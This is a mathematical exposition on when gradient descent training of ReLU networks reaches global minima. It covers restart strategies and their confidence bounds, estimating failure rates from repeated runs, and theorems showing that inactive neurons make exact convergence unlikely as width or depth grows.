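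Every point with zero gradient and two nonzero neurons is either a global minimum or a saddle point. Gradient flow on the population risk converges to a global minimum from every start outside a set of volume zero, which a Gaussian draw lands in with probability zero. The mean loss also tends to zero, because gradient flow never raises the loss and the initial loss has a finite mean.

The theorem gives no rate, and starts close to the exceptional set can take arbitrarily long.

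From small starting weights, both neurons first turn towards the direction halfway between the teacher's two vectors and approach a saddle point. They then separate along the difference between those vectors. A second theorem estimates the time until the neurons have moved a fixed small distance from the halfway direction as

$$\frac1\mu\ln\frac{r^{\mu}}{s},$$

up to a bounded error. Here r is the average length of the neurons' starting weights, s is their initial separation along the difference direction, and μ is the speed of escape from the saddle. For perpendicular teacher vectors μ is about 0.60, so making s ten times smaller adds about 3.9 units of time.

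The escape-time theorem requires s to be not much smaller than typical, and both neurons to start with positive components along the halfway direction and components of opposite sign along the difference direction. A Gaussian draw satisfies these sign conditions with probability 1/8, so the escape-time estimate covers at most an eighth of starts. The almost-every-start theorem covers all but a negligible set of starts but gives no rate. If the escape-time formula held for every Gaussian start, the time needed would grow only like ln(1/δ), because s is below a fraction δ of its typical size with probability of order δ. Li and colleagues list a high-probability escape time from a random start as an open problem.

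### Restarts

If each run succeeds with probability at least p, independently of the others, then r runs all fail with probability at most

$$(1-p)^r.$$

To bring this below δ, r must be at least ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − p)), which is roughly ln(1/δ)/p when p is small.

| Success probability p | Runs for 99% confidence | Runs for a failure probability of one in a million | Average number of runs until the first success |
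|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 7 | 20 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 17 | 49 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 35 | 104 | 8 |
| 1/1,000 | 4,603 | 13,809 | 1,000 |

With p = 1/4, sixteen runs just miss 99% confidence, since they all fail with probability 1.002%.

Restarts can succeed more often when their starting points are not drawn independently. In the convolutional network, Du, Lee and colleagues draw one pair (v, a) and train from all four sign combinations. One of these satisfies both sign conditions, so at least one of the four runs is certain to succeed if the learning rate is small enough. With four independent draws, the probability of at least one success would be 68%.

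Restarts also help when every run would eventually succeed but some would take very long. In the previous section's example with loss −w⁴/4, the mean time to reach ±1 was infinite. If the user stops each unsuccessful run after 1.5 units of time and draws a new start, the mean total time is at most 3 units, because half of all starts succeed within that limit. Reaching a 99% chance of success takes at most seven runs, or 10.5 units, compared with 5,000 units for a single run without a time limit.

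Restarts also reduce the number of gradient evaluations needed in the example of Fehrman, Gess and Jentzen's bound. There, for a run that starts near the valley floor, lowering the failure probability from 30% to 3% raised the number of evaluations from 100 million to a trillion. Three independent runs at the 30% setting all fail with probability at most 2.7% and use only 300 million. If just one random start in ten is near enough to the floor, the success probability p of a single run falls from 0.7 to 0.07. Getting the failure probability below 3% then takes 49 runs, which still use only 4.9 billion evaluations.

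The formula (1 − p)^r applies only if each restart redraws every random quantity that p is taken over. For Daniely's theorem with success probability 1/4, that means redrawing both the starting weights and the examples.

### Choosing the best run

When the lowest possible loss is zero, as in the convolutional example, a loss near zero identifies a successful run, and the user can stop restarting. In the single-neuron problem, OPT is unknown, so no loss value proves success. The user can still keep the result with the lowest loss, because it is at least as good as the result of any successful run.

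Comparing runs by population risk requires fresh examples, because two runs can both reach zero training loss and still differ on new inputs. Awasthi and colleagues suggest using an independent sample to choose among the weights of one run, and the same method works across runs. If the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, about 10,200 fresh examples are enough to estimate the risks of all 17 runs to within 0.02 with probability 99%. The run with the lowest estimate then has a risk within 0.04 of the best run's. A single run would need about 6,600 examples for the same precision, so the number of examples needed grows slowly with the number of runs.

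Restarts also improve the earlier bound ε + δB on the mean of a loss that cannot exceed B. For the best of r runs, it becomes

$$\mathbb E[L_{\text{best}}]\le \varepsilon+B(1-p)^r.$$

If the loss has no upper limit but a single run has a finite mean loss μ, a similar bound holds. When all runs fail, the best loss is at most that of the first run, and the other r − 1 runs fail independently of it, so

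$$\mathbb E[L_{\text{best}}]\le \varepsilon+\mu(1-p)^{r-1}.$$

For p = 1/4 and r = 17, the last term is 1% of μ.

In the two-valley example with a fixed learning rate, μ tends to infinity as training continues. No fixed number of restarts changes this, because all r starts diverge with a positive probability that does not depend on the number of steps. Including the starting weights among the candidates solves the problem, because the chosen loss then never exceeds the initial loss, which averages 0.5. At η = 0.2, the mean loss then tends to about 0.03, even with a single run.

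### Restarts compared with added width

Restarts can replace the extra width that the theorems for wide networks require. If a two-layer network is just wide enough for a guarantee with δ = 0.1, three independent runs all fail with probability at most 0.001, and six with probability at most one in a million. The table compares the total computation with that of a single run of a wider network, assuming that the computation per step is proportional to the width.

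| Target failure probability | Restarts | Wider network, condition of Song and Yang | Wider network, 2018 condition with 1/δ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 times the work | 3.4 times | 1 million times |
| One in a million | 6 times the work | 11 times | 10¹⁵ times |

This comparison is between guarantees, but extra width can be much more effective in actual training. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) simulate gradient flow on the population risk from 10,000 random starts per width, using a teacher with 17 ReLU neurons whose weight vectors are perpendicular. The student network reached the global minimum in 13.09% of runs with 17 neurons, 59.29% with 18, and 99.63% with 19.

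Matching the 99.63% at width 19 would take 40 runs at width 17 or seven at width 18. However, a second table in the paper gives 13.25%, 64.18% and 77.50% for gradient descent at widths 17, 18 and 19, and by those figures 11 runs at width 17 would match width 19. Adding the two neurons still takes much less computation than 11 runs, since it increases the computation per step by only 12%.

Safran and Shamir (2015), in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*, describe a more extreme case. They define a basin as a convex region of weights in which every local minimum is also a minimum over the whole region. On a dataset from earlier work, a single neuron almost always starts in a bad basin. A two-layer network with on the order of ln d neurons, where d is the input dimension, almost always starts in a basin that contains a global minimum. The result concerns only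 the shape of the loss, so it does not prove that gradient descent stays in the basin and finds the minimum.

A simplified model shows how width can have such a large advantage over restarts. Suppose a good start needs, for each of 30 coordinates, at least one neuron whose weight has the right sign. A single neuron has all 30 signs right with probability 2⁻³⁰, so 99% confidence takes about five billion restarts. With m neurons, the chance that some coordinate has no neuron with the right sign is at most 30·2⁻ᵐ, so 12 neurons are enough for the same confidence. Width helps because different neurons can satisfy different requirements, while each restart of a single neuron has to satisfy all of them at once. Restarts have the advantage when every neuron has to meet the same condition.

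In the earlier example of a ReLU network trained on one input, each neuron was useful with probability 1/4. Reducing the failure probability to 1% took 17 neurons, which is also the number of restarts needed when p = 1/4. Seventeen one-neuron runs involve the same number of random draws as one run with 17 neurons, and one step of all 17 runs takes about as much computation as one step of the larger network.

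Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, give another reason to expect width to help. Once a network is wide enough, the probability of starting within a fixed distance of a global minimum grows with width, because a wider network can represent the same function in more ways.

### Estimating the failure rate from repeated runs

When no theorem gives a useful value of p, the user can estimate it from repeated runs. If the true failure rate is q, then N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. The 95% upper confidence limit after N successes is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

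$$q=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac3N.$$

| Successful runs, with no failures | Failure rates still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 60 | up to 4.9% |
| 100 | up to 3.0% |
| 1,000 | up to 0.30% |

The approximation 3/N is poor for five runs, where it gives 60%, but accurate from about 20 runs on. Tsikouras and colleagues had 20 successful runs at each of three widths, so each width could still have a failure rate of up to 14%. The 4.9% limit for all 60 runs applies only to the average failure rate over the three widths. Confirming a failure rate below 1% takes 299 successful runs, and confirming one below one in a million takes about three million. For failure probabilities that small, a theorem is often the only practical evidence.

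Chatterjee plots the mean training loss over five random seeds on a logarithmic scale. Losses can't be negative, so when the mean is low, all five losses are low too, at most five times the mean. But a high mean can come from one failed run or from several. If four runs end at a loss of 10⁻⁸ and one is stuck at 1, the mean is 0.2, the same as if all five had ended at 0.2. A restart would probably solve the problem in the first case but might not help at all in the second. So the mean curve for Chatterjee's standard Gaussian starts with five neurons per layer does not show how many runs failed.

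The recommended positive start uses fixed weights, so its five full-batch runs can differ only in their synthetic data. Five good results therefore cannot show how much the outcome depends on luck in the initialisation. For the Gaussian starts, even five successes would have been weak evidence, because a method that fails 20% of the time succeeds five times in a row with probability 33%.

Li and colleagues also average over five seeds per setting when they measure how the escape time grows with the dimension. Their fitted slopes, 0.48 and 0.55, are close to the predicted 0.5. This supports the formula for typical starts, but five runs are unlikely to include one of the rare slow starts that a high-probability bound would have to cover.

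Huang and colleagues did 10,000 runs per width, enough to report the whole distribution of outcomes. The final losses cluster around separate levels, according to how many neurons point away from the teacher neurons they should match. At width 17, 28% of runs ended with one such neuron, 29% with two and 19% with three. The mean loss would fall between these levels, and few runs would end near it. With one more neuron, no runs ended with exactly one misdirected neuron, but some ended with two, three or four.

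The samples are also large enough to compare the paper's two tables. Chance could explain the difference between the success rates at width 17, which are 13.09% and 13.25%. But the rates at width 18, 59.29% and 64.18%, differ by about seven standard errors, so the simulations behind the two tables must have differed in some way.

*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) measures how success depends on the starting point. For a single neuron learning from a single-neuron teacher, it tests 20 starting angles between 0 and 180 degrees, each with a positive and a negative output weight. The results show which starts succeed, so they can be used to predict the success rate for other distributions of starting weights, as long as success depends only on the angle and the output sign. With Xavier (Glorot) initialisation, the success rate rises slightly with the input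 dimension.

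## Theorems in which wider networks fail more often

In the theorem of Du and colleagues and in the simulations of Huang and colleagues, wider networks succeed more often. Jentzen and Riekert (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, prove a seemingly opposite result under a very strict standard of success. They show that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer trained by SGD, Adam or a related method, the probability of reaching the lowest possible population risk tends to zero as the width grows. A run counts as a failure even if its final risk is a trillionth above the minimum.

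### Neurons that never receive a gradient

Each neuron in this network has a bias b, so it outputs max(0, w·x + b). Suppose that every input coordinate lies between 0 and 1. The weighted sum is then never larger than b plus the positive weights. If

$$b+\sum_{j=1}^d \max(0,w_j) < 0$$

at the start, the neuron outputs zero on every possible input. Small changes to w and b make no difference to this, so their gradient is zero whichever examples the minibatch contains. The update leaves them unchanged, the neuron is still inactive at the next step, and the same argument applies again. The neuron therefore stays inactive for the whole run.

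The SGD variants Momentum, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adam combine gradients from several steps, but they do not help because they never move a weight whose past gradients were all zero. The argument also holds for every learning rate and any number of steps.

If each of the m neurons independently starts inactive with probability p, the probability that none of them does is

$$(1-p)^m \le e^{-pm}.$$

If each neuron is independently inactive with probability p = 1%, a network of about 460 neurons has a 99% chance of containing at least one inactive neuron. With 1,000 neurons, the chance that none are inactive is about 4 in 100,000.

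The actual value of p depends strongly on the input dimension d. A common default draws a neuron's weights and bias uniformly from the same symmetric interval. The chance that exactly j of the weights are positive is then the binomial coefficient divided by 2ᵈ. The bias is negative with probability 1/2, and it outweighs j positive weights with probability 1/(j + 1)!. For inputs between 0 and 1, this gives

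$$p=\frac{1}{2^{d+1}}\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom dj\frac{1}{(j+1)!}.$$

| Input dimension d | Chance p that a neuron starts inactive | Width at which an inactive neuron is 99% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 10 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 455 |
| 20 | 0.008% | about 60,000 |
| 100 | about 10⁻²⁴ | about 4·10²⁴ |

The infinite-width limit is therefore informative about real networks only when the inputs have few dimensions. The proofs consider neurons that are inactive on the whole input domain, but a neuron also receives no gradient if it is inactive on just the training examples, which can be much more likely.

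### Why one unused neuron rules out the exact minimum

Let Iₘ be the lowest population risk that a network with m neurons can achieve. A network with m neurons, one of them inactive, computes the same function as a network with m − 1 neurons, so its risk is at least Iₘ₋₁ at every step. Jentzen and Riekert show that Iₘ₋₁ is strictly larger than Iₘ.

Take the best network with m − 1 neurons and let e(x) be its error at input x. Adding a neuron with a small output weight v changes the risk by approximately

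$$2v\,\mathbb E\big[e(x)\max(0,w\cdot x+b)\big].$$

If this average is nonzero for some w and b, a small v of the right sign lowers the risk. If it is zero for every w and b, the error must be zero almost everywhere, because sums of ReLU neurons can approximate any continuous function. An extra neuron therefore always helps unless the smaller network already represents the target exactly. It follows that

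$$\Pr(\text{the risk gets arbitrarily close to } I_m)\le e^{-pm}.$$

The theorem assumes that m − 1 neurons cannot represent the target and that a best network of that width exists. Existing proofs show that one exists when the target is continuous and the inputs have a suitable density. The theorem excludes targets that are small ReLU networks, such as the teacher networks used by Huang and colleagues.

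An example shows how little an unused neuron may cost. Let the target be x², with x uniform between −1 and 1. A network with m neurons computes a function with at most m kinks, so it consists of at most m + 1 straight pieces. The best fit uses pieces of equal length, and for even m the network can produce it, which gives

$$I_m=\frac{4}{45\,(m+1)^4}.$$

With 460 neurons, the lowest possible risk is about 1.97·10⁻¹², and leaving one neuron unused raises it by 0.9% to 1.8%. Under the uniform default, a quarter of all neurons start inactive on this interval. The remaining 345 could still reach a risk of about 6·10⁻¹², compared with 0.089 for the best constant function. Gradient descent may not reach these minimum risks.

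The mean risk would hardly reveal this kind of failure. The theorem implies that the mean gap to the minimum is at least

$$\left(1-e^{-pm}\right)\left(I_{m-1}-I_m\right),$$

which is about 2·10⁻¹⁴ in the example with 460 neurons. The failure probability tends to one as the width grows, but this lower bound on the mean tends to zero. A proof that the mean risk vanishes with increasing width would be perfectly consistent with the theorem.

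Runs can also stop at much worse levels. Jentzen and Riekert prove that if no finite network represents the target, the risk of an m-neuron network has local minima at the levels I₀, I₁, …, Iₘ. They construct these minima by adding inactive neurons to the best network of each smaller width. With four neurons and the target x², three of the levels are 0.089, 0.0011 and 0.00014. The theorem does not establish how often training ends at each level.

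A user can check for inactive neurons before training and redraw their weights. This removes the obstacle the proof relies on, but it doesn't guarantee success, because neurons can also become inactive during training.

### Deep networks and the training loss

*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) proves a similar theorem for the training loss of deep ReLU networks. Inactive neurons in the first hidden layer stay inactive for the same reason as before, but the proof that they raise the lowest achievable loss is different and requires three inactive neurons instead of one.

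Three ReLU neurons with the same weights and different biases can form a narrow spike that is nonzero on one training example and zero on all the others. Connecting the spike to the second layer changes the output on that example alone. Adjusting this connection can move the second layer's inputs continuously from those of one training example to those of another, so the output can take any value strictly between the outputs on those two examples. When this brings the output closer to its target, the training loss falls. Separate arguments cover the remaining cases, such as a network with the same output on every example.

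The probability of ever reaching the lowest training loss is therefore at most the probability of having fewer than three inactive neurons. This bound falls exponentially with the width of the first layer. If each neuron has a p = 1% chance of being inactive, a first layer of about 840 neurons has a 99% chance of containing at least three inactive ones.

The theorem requires distinct training inputs and a minimum training loss above zero. The starting biases must also not be vanishingly small compared with the weights, since a neuron needs a sufficiently negative bias to be inactive on the whole input range. The proof covers eight accelerated or adaptive variants of SGD, including Adam, but not AdamW, which shrinks the weights at every step. Shrinking an inactive neuron's weights and bias by the same factor would not activate it, so the mechanism probably applies to AdamW too.

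The theorem proves that the probability of converging to the minimum tends to zero, but one sentence in the paper's introduction mistakenly gives the limit as one.

### Failing to approach the optimal risk

A run can miss the exact minimum and still get extremely close to it, and a few inactive neurons are not enough to keep it far away. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) considers a more severe case, in which a whole hidden layer is inactive. No information about the input then reaches the output, so the network computes a constant function. The weights up to and including that layer all have zero gradient, so the layer never recovers.

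If the best prediction depends on the input, a constant function cannot be optimal. Let G be the gap between the risk of the best constant and the lowest risk the network can achieve, and let q be the probability that some hidden layer starts inactive. With probability at least q, the risk stays at least G above the minimum throughout training. Since q is positive for every fixed architecture, the risk does not converge in probability to its minimum.

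The theorem covers many losses and optimisers, and activation functions with a flat piece, including the ReLU and its powers. It needs the condition on the target because, when the best prediction is constant, standard SGD reaches the optimal risk with probability 1, as shown by an earlier theorem that Do, Jentzen and Riekert cite.

The probability q depends on width and depth in opposite ways. In a network with one hidden layer, all m neurons must be inactive, which has probability pᵐ. For p = 1/4 and ten neurons, this is about one in a million. In later layers, the inputs are outputs of ReLU neurons and so are never negative. A layer is therefore certain to be inactive if all its weights and biases are negative. With symmetric starting weights and at most l neurons per layer, this has probability at least

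$$2^{-l(l+1)}.$$

For a network with H hidden layers, Do, Hannibal and Jentzen use this fact to show that

$$q\ge 1-\left(1-2^{-l(l+1)}\right)^{H-1}.$$

| Neurons per layer | Chance that all weights and biases of one layer are negative | Later hidden layers needed for q = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 293 |
| 3 | 0.02% | about 18,900 |
| 5 | about 10⁻⁹ | 4.9 billion |
| 10 | about 8·10⁻³⁴ | about 6·10³³ |

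The 2025 theorem on the optimal risk reaches the same conclusion for general architectures. The failure probability tends to one if the width stays bounded and the depth grows without limit. If the width also grows, the theorem requires the depth to grow faster than every exponential in the square of the width. The theorem therefore applies to narrow, extremely deep networks, and it gives no reason to expect that adding neurons to an ordinary network makes large failures more common.

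Here the probability statement directly implies that the mean gap is at least qG at every step. For the target x² and ten neurons in one hidden layer, with p = 1/4, this bound is about 8·10⁻⁸. Do, Jentzen and Riekert state their version for a capped gap, in which any gap above a chosen limit counts as equal to the limit. The cap makes the statement stronger, because rare, enormous losses like those in the two-valley example cannot keep a capped mean high.

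### Comparison with the theorems in which width ensures success

The theorem of Du and colleagues concerns a fixed training set and a network wide enough to fit it exactly, whereas the theorems on failure assume that an exact fit is impossible.

| | Du and colleagues | Jentzen and Riekert | Do, Hannibal and Jentzen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Training loss | Population risk | Training loss |
| Exact fit | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
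| What grows | Width, for a fixed training set | Width, for a fixed target | Width or depth, with enough data to prevent an exact fit |
| Success | Training loss falls exponentially to zero | Risk gets arbitrarily close to the lowest value for that width | Training loss reaches the lowest value for that architecture |

For the training loss, the assumptions are incompatible. A network with n − 1 neurons in its first hidden layer can fit any targets on n distinct inputs. The layer's weights can project the inputs onto a line where they remain distinct, and its biases can place one kink at every projected input except the last. The output is then piecewise linear and can pass through all n targets. Adding a constant makes this output positive, so any later hidden layers can pass it on unchanged.

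The theorem of Do, Hannibal and Jentzen can therefore apply only if the first layer has fewer than n − 1 neurons. The bounds for general inputs in the wide-network theorems require at least on the order of n² neurons. In the deep-network theorem, the training set must grow as the width grows without limit, because with a fixed training set the minimum training loss would become zero at some finite width and the theorem would no longer apply.

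A single run of gradient descent can fit the training data exactly and still fail to minimize the population risk. Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons, 100 of which start inactive. The other 9,900 can still fit 1,000 training examples exactly, so the training loss may fall to zero, but the population risk stays above the lowest value that 10,000 neurons could achieve. The theorem of Jentzen and Riekert covers this case because it makes almost no assumptions about the examples used in the updates, which can come from a fixed training set or from the whole population.

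Inactive neurons also do not undermine the argument of Du and colleagues. Their Gram matrix is an average over neurons, about half of which contribute nothing on any given input. The argument therefore only requires enough neurons to be active, whereas reaching the exact minimum requires all of them.

An exact fit is clearly impossible for a known curved target such as x², because a ReLU network with finitely many neurons computes a piecewise linear function. For a real dataset and a deep network, Do, Jentzen and Riekert note that it is not yet clear how to check whether an exact fit is impossible.

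### Good but non-optimal endpoints

If wide networks almost never reach a global minimum outside the exact-fit setting, their practical success must have another explanation. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen conclude that the training loss can only converge to levels above the minimum, and that these levels should therefore be close to it. Several proofs confirm this in simplified settings, for example with one-dimensional inputs and only the biases trained.

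*Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks* (Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert, 2022) analyses gradient flow on simplified networks with one hidden layer. It proves that, with high probability, training from a single random initialisation avoids all local minima whose risk is much higher than the global minimum's and converges to a point with zero gradient and a risk very close to the optimum. As the training time and the width increase, the risk converges to zero in probability.

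In their simulations of SGD and Adam on shallow and deep networks, runs typically ended near the optimal risk but not at a global minimum. This agrees with the calculation for x², in which the achievable risk was still tiny after a quarter of the neurons were lost.

Convergence in probability also implies that the capped mean risk tends to zero, but the ordinary mean may not. Proving that the mean is small would not prove that any run reaches a global minimum.

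### A large failure caused by zero biases

Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020) prove in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* that, for a large class of one-dimensional data distributions, gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network ends with high probability in a bad local minimum. The theorem covers the common choice of He initialisation with all biases starting at zero. The biases move too little during training, so the network essentially performs linear regression even when the target is not linear.

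A small example shows how this can happen. A neuron with a one-dimensional input, weight w and bias b has its kink at −b/w, so with zero biases every kink starts at x = 0. Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3, with targets 2, 0 and 4. While every kink stays below 1, the network is a straight line on these inputs. The best line is f(x) = x, with errors of −1, 2 and −1.

These errors sum to zero, and so do their products with the inputs. For every neuron active on the data, the gradients with respect to its weight, bias and output weight are combinations of these two sums, so all the gradients are zero. If every input weight is nonzero, small parameter changes leave the kinks below 1, so the network is at a local minimum with a total squared error of 6. A kink at x = 2 would allow a perfect fit.

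This failure does not involve inactive neurons. If there are inputs on both sides of zero, a neuron with zero bias and a nonzero weight is active for the inputs on one side. Zero biases therefore remove the obstacle in Jentzen and Riekert's theorem, but they can create a more serious one.

It does not contradict the theorem of Du and colleagues either. With all kinks at zero, each neuron's starting gradient, as a function of x, is linear on one side of zero and vanishes on the other. The Gram matrix then has rank at most four at any width, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero whenever there are five or more training inputs. In the example, three inputs on the same side are enough to make it zero. The network of Du and colleagues has no separate biases, but adding a constant coordinate to every input would have the same effect. Their initialisation would then draw the biases from a Gaussian,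 which spreads out the kinks and avoids this degeneracy.

In the example, the problem would show up in the mean loss. If training ends at the bad minimum with probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared error averaged over runs is at least 6(1 − δ), although the best possible error is zero. Clipping the outputs to the range of the targets would not change this bound, because the failed network's predictions, 1, 2 and 3, already lie between 0 and 4.
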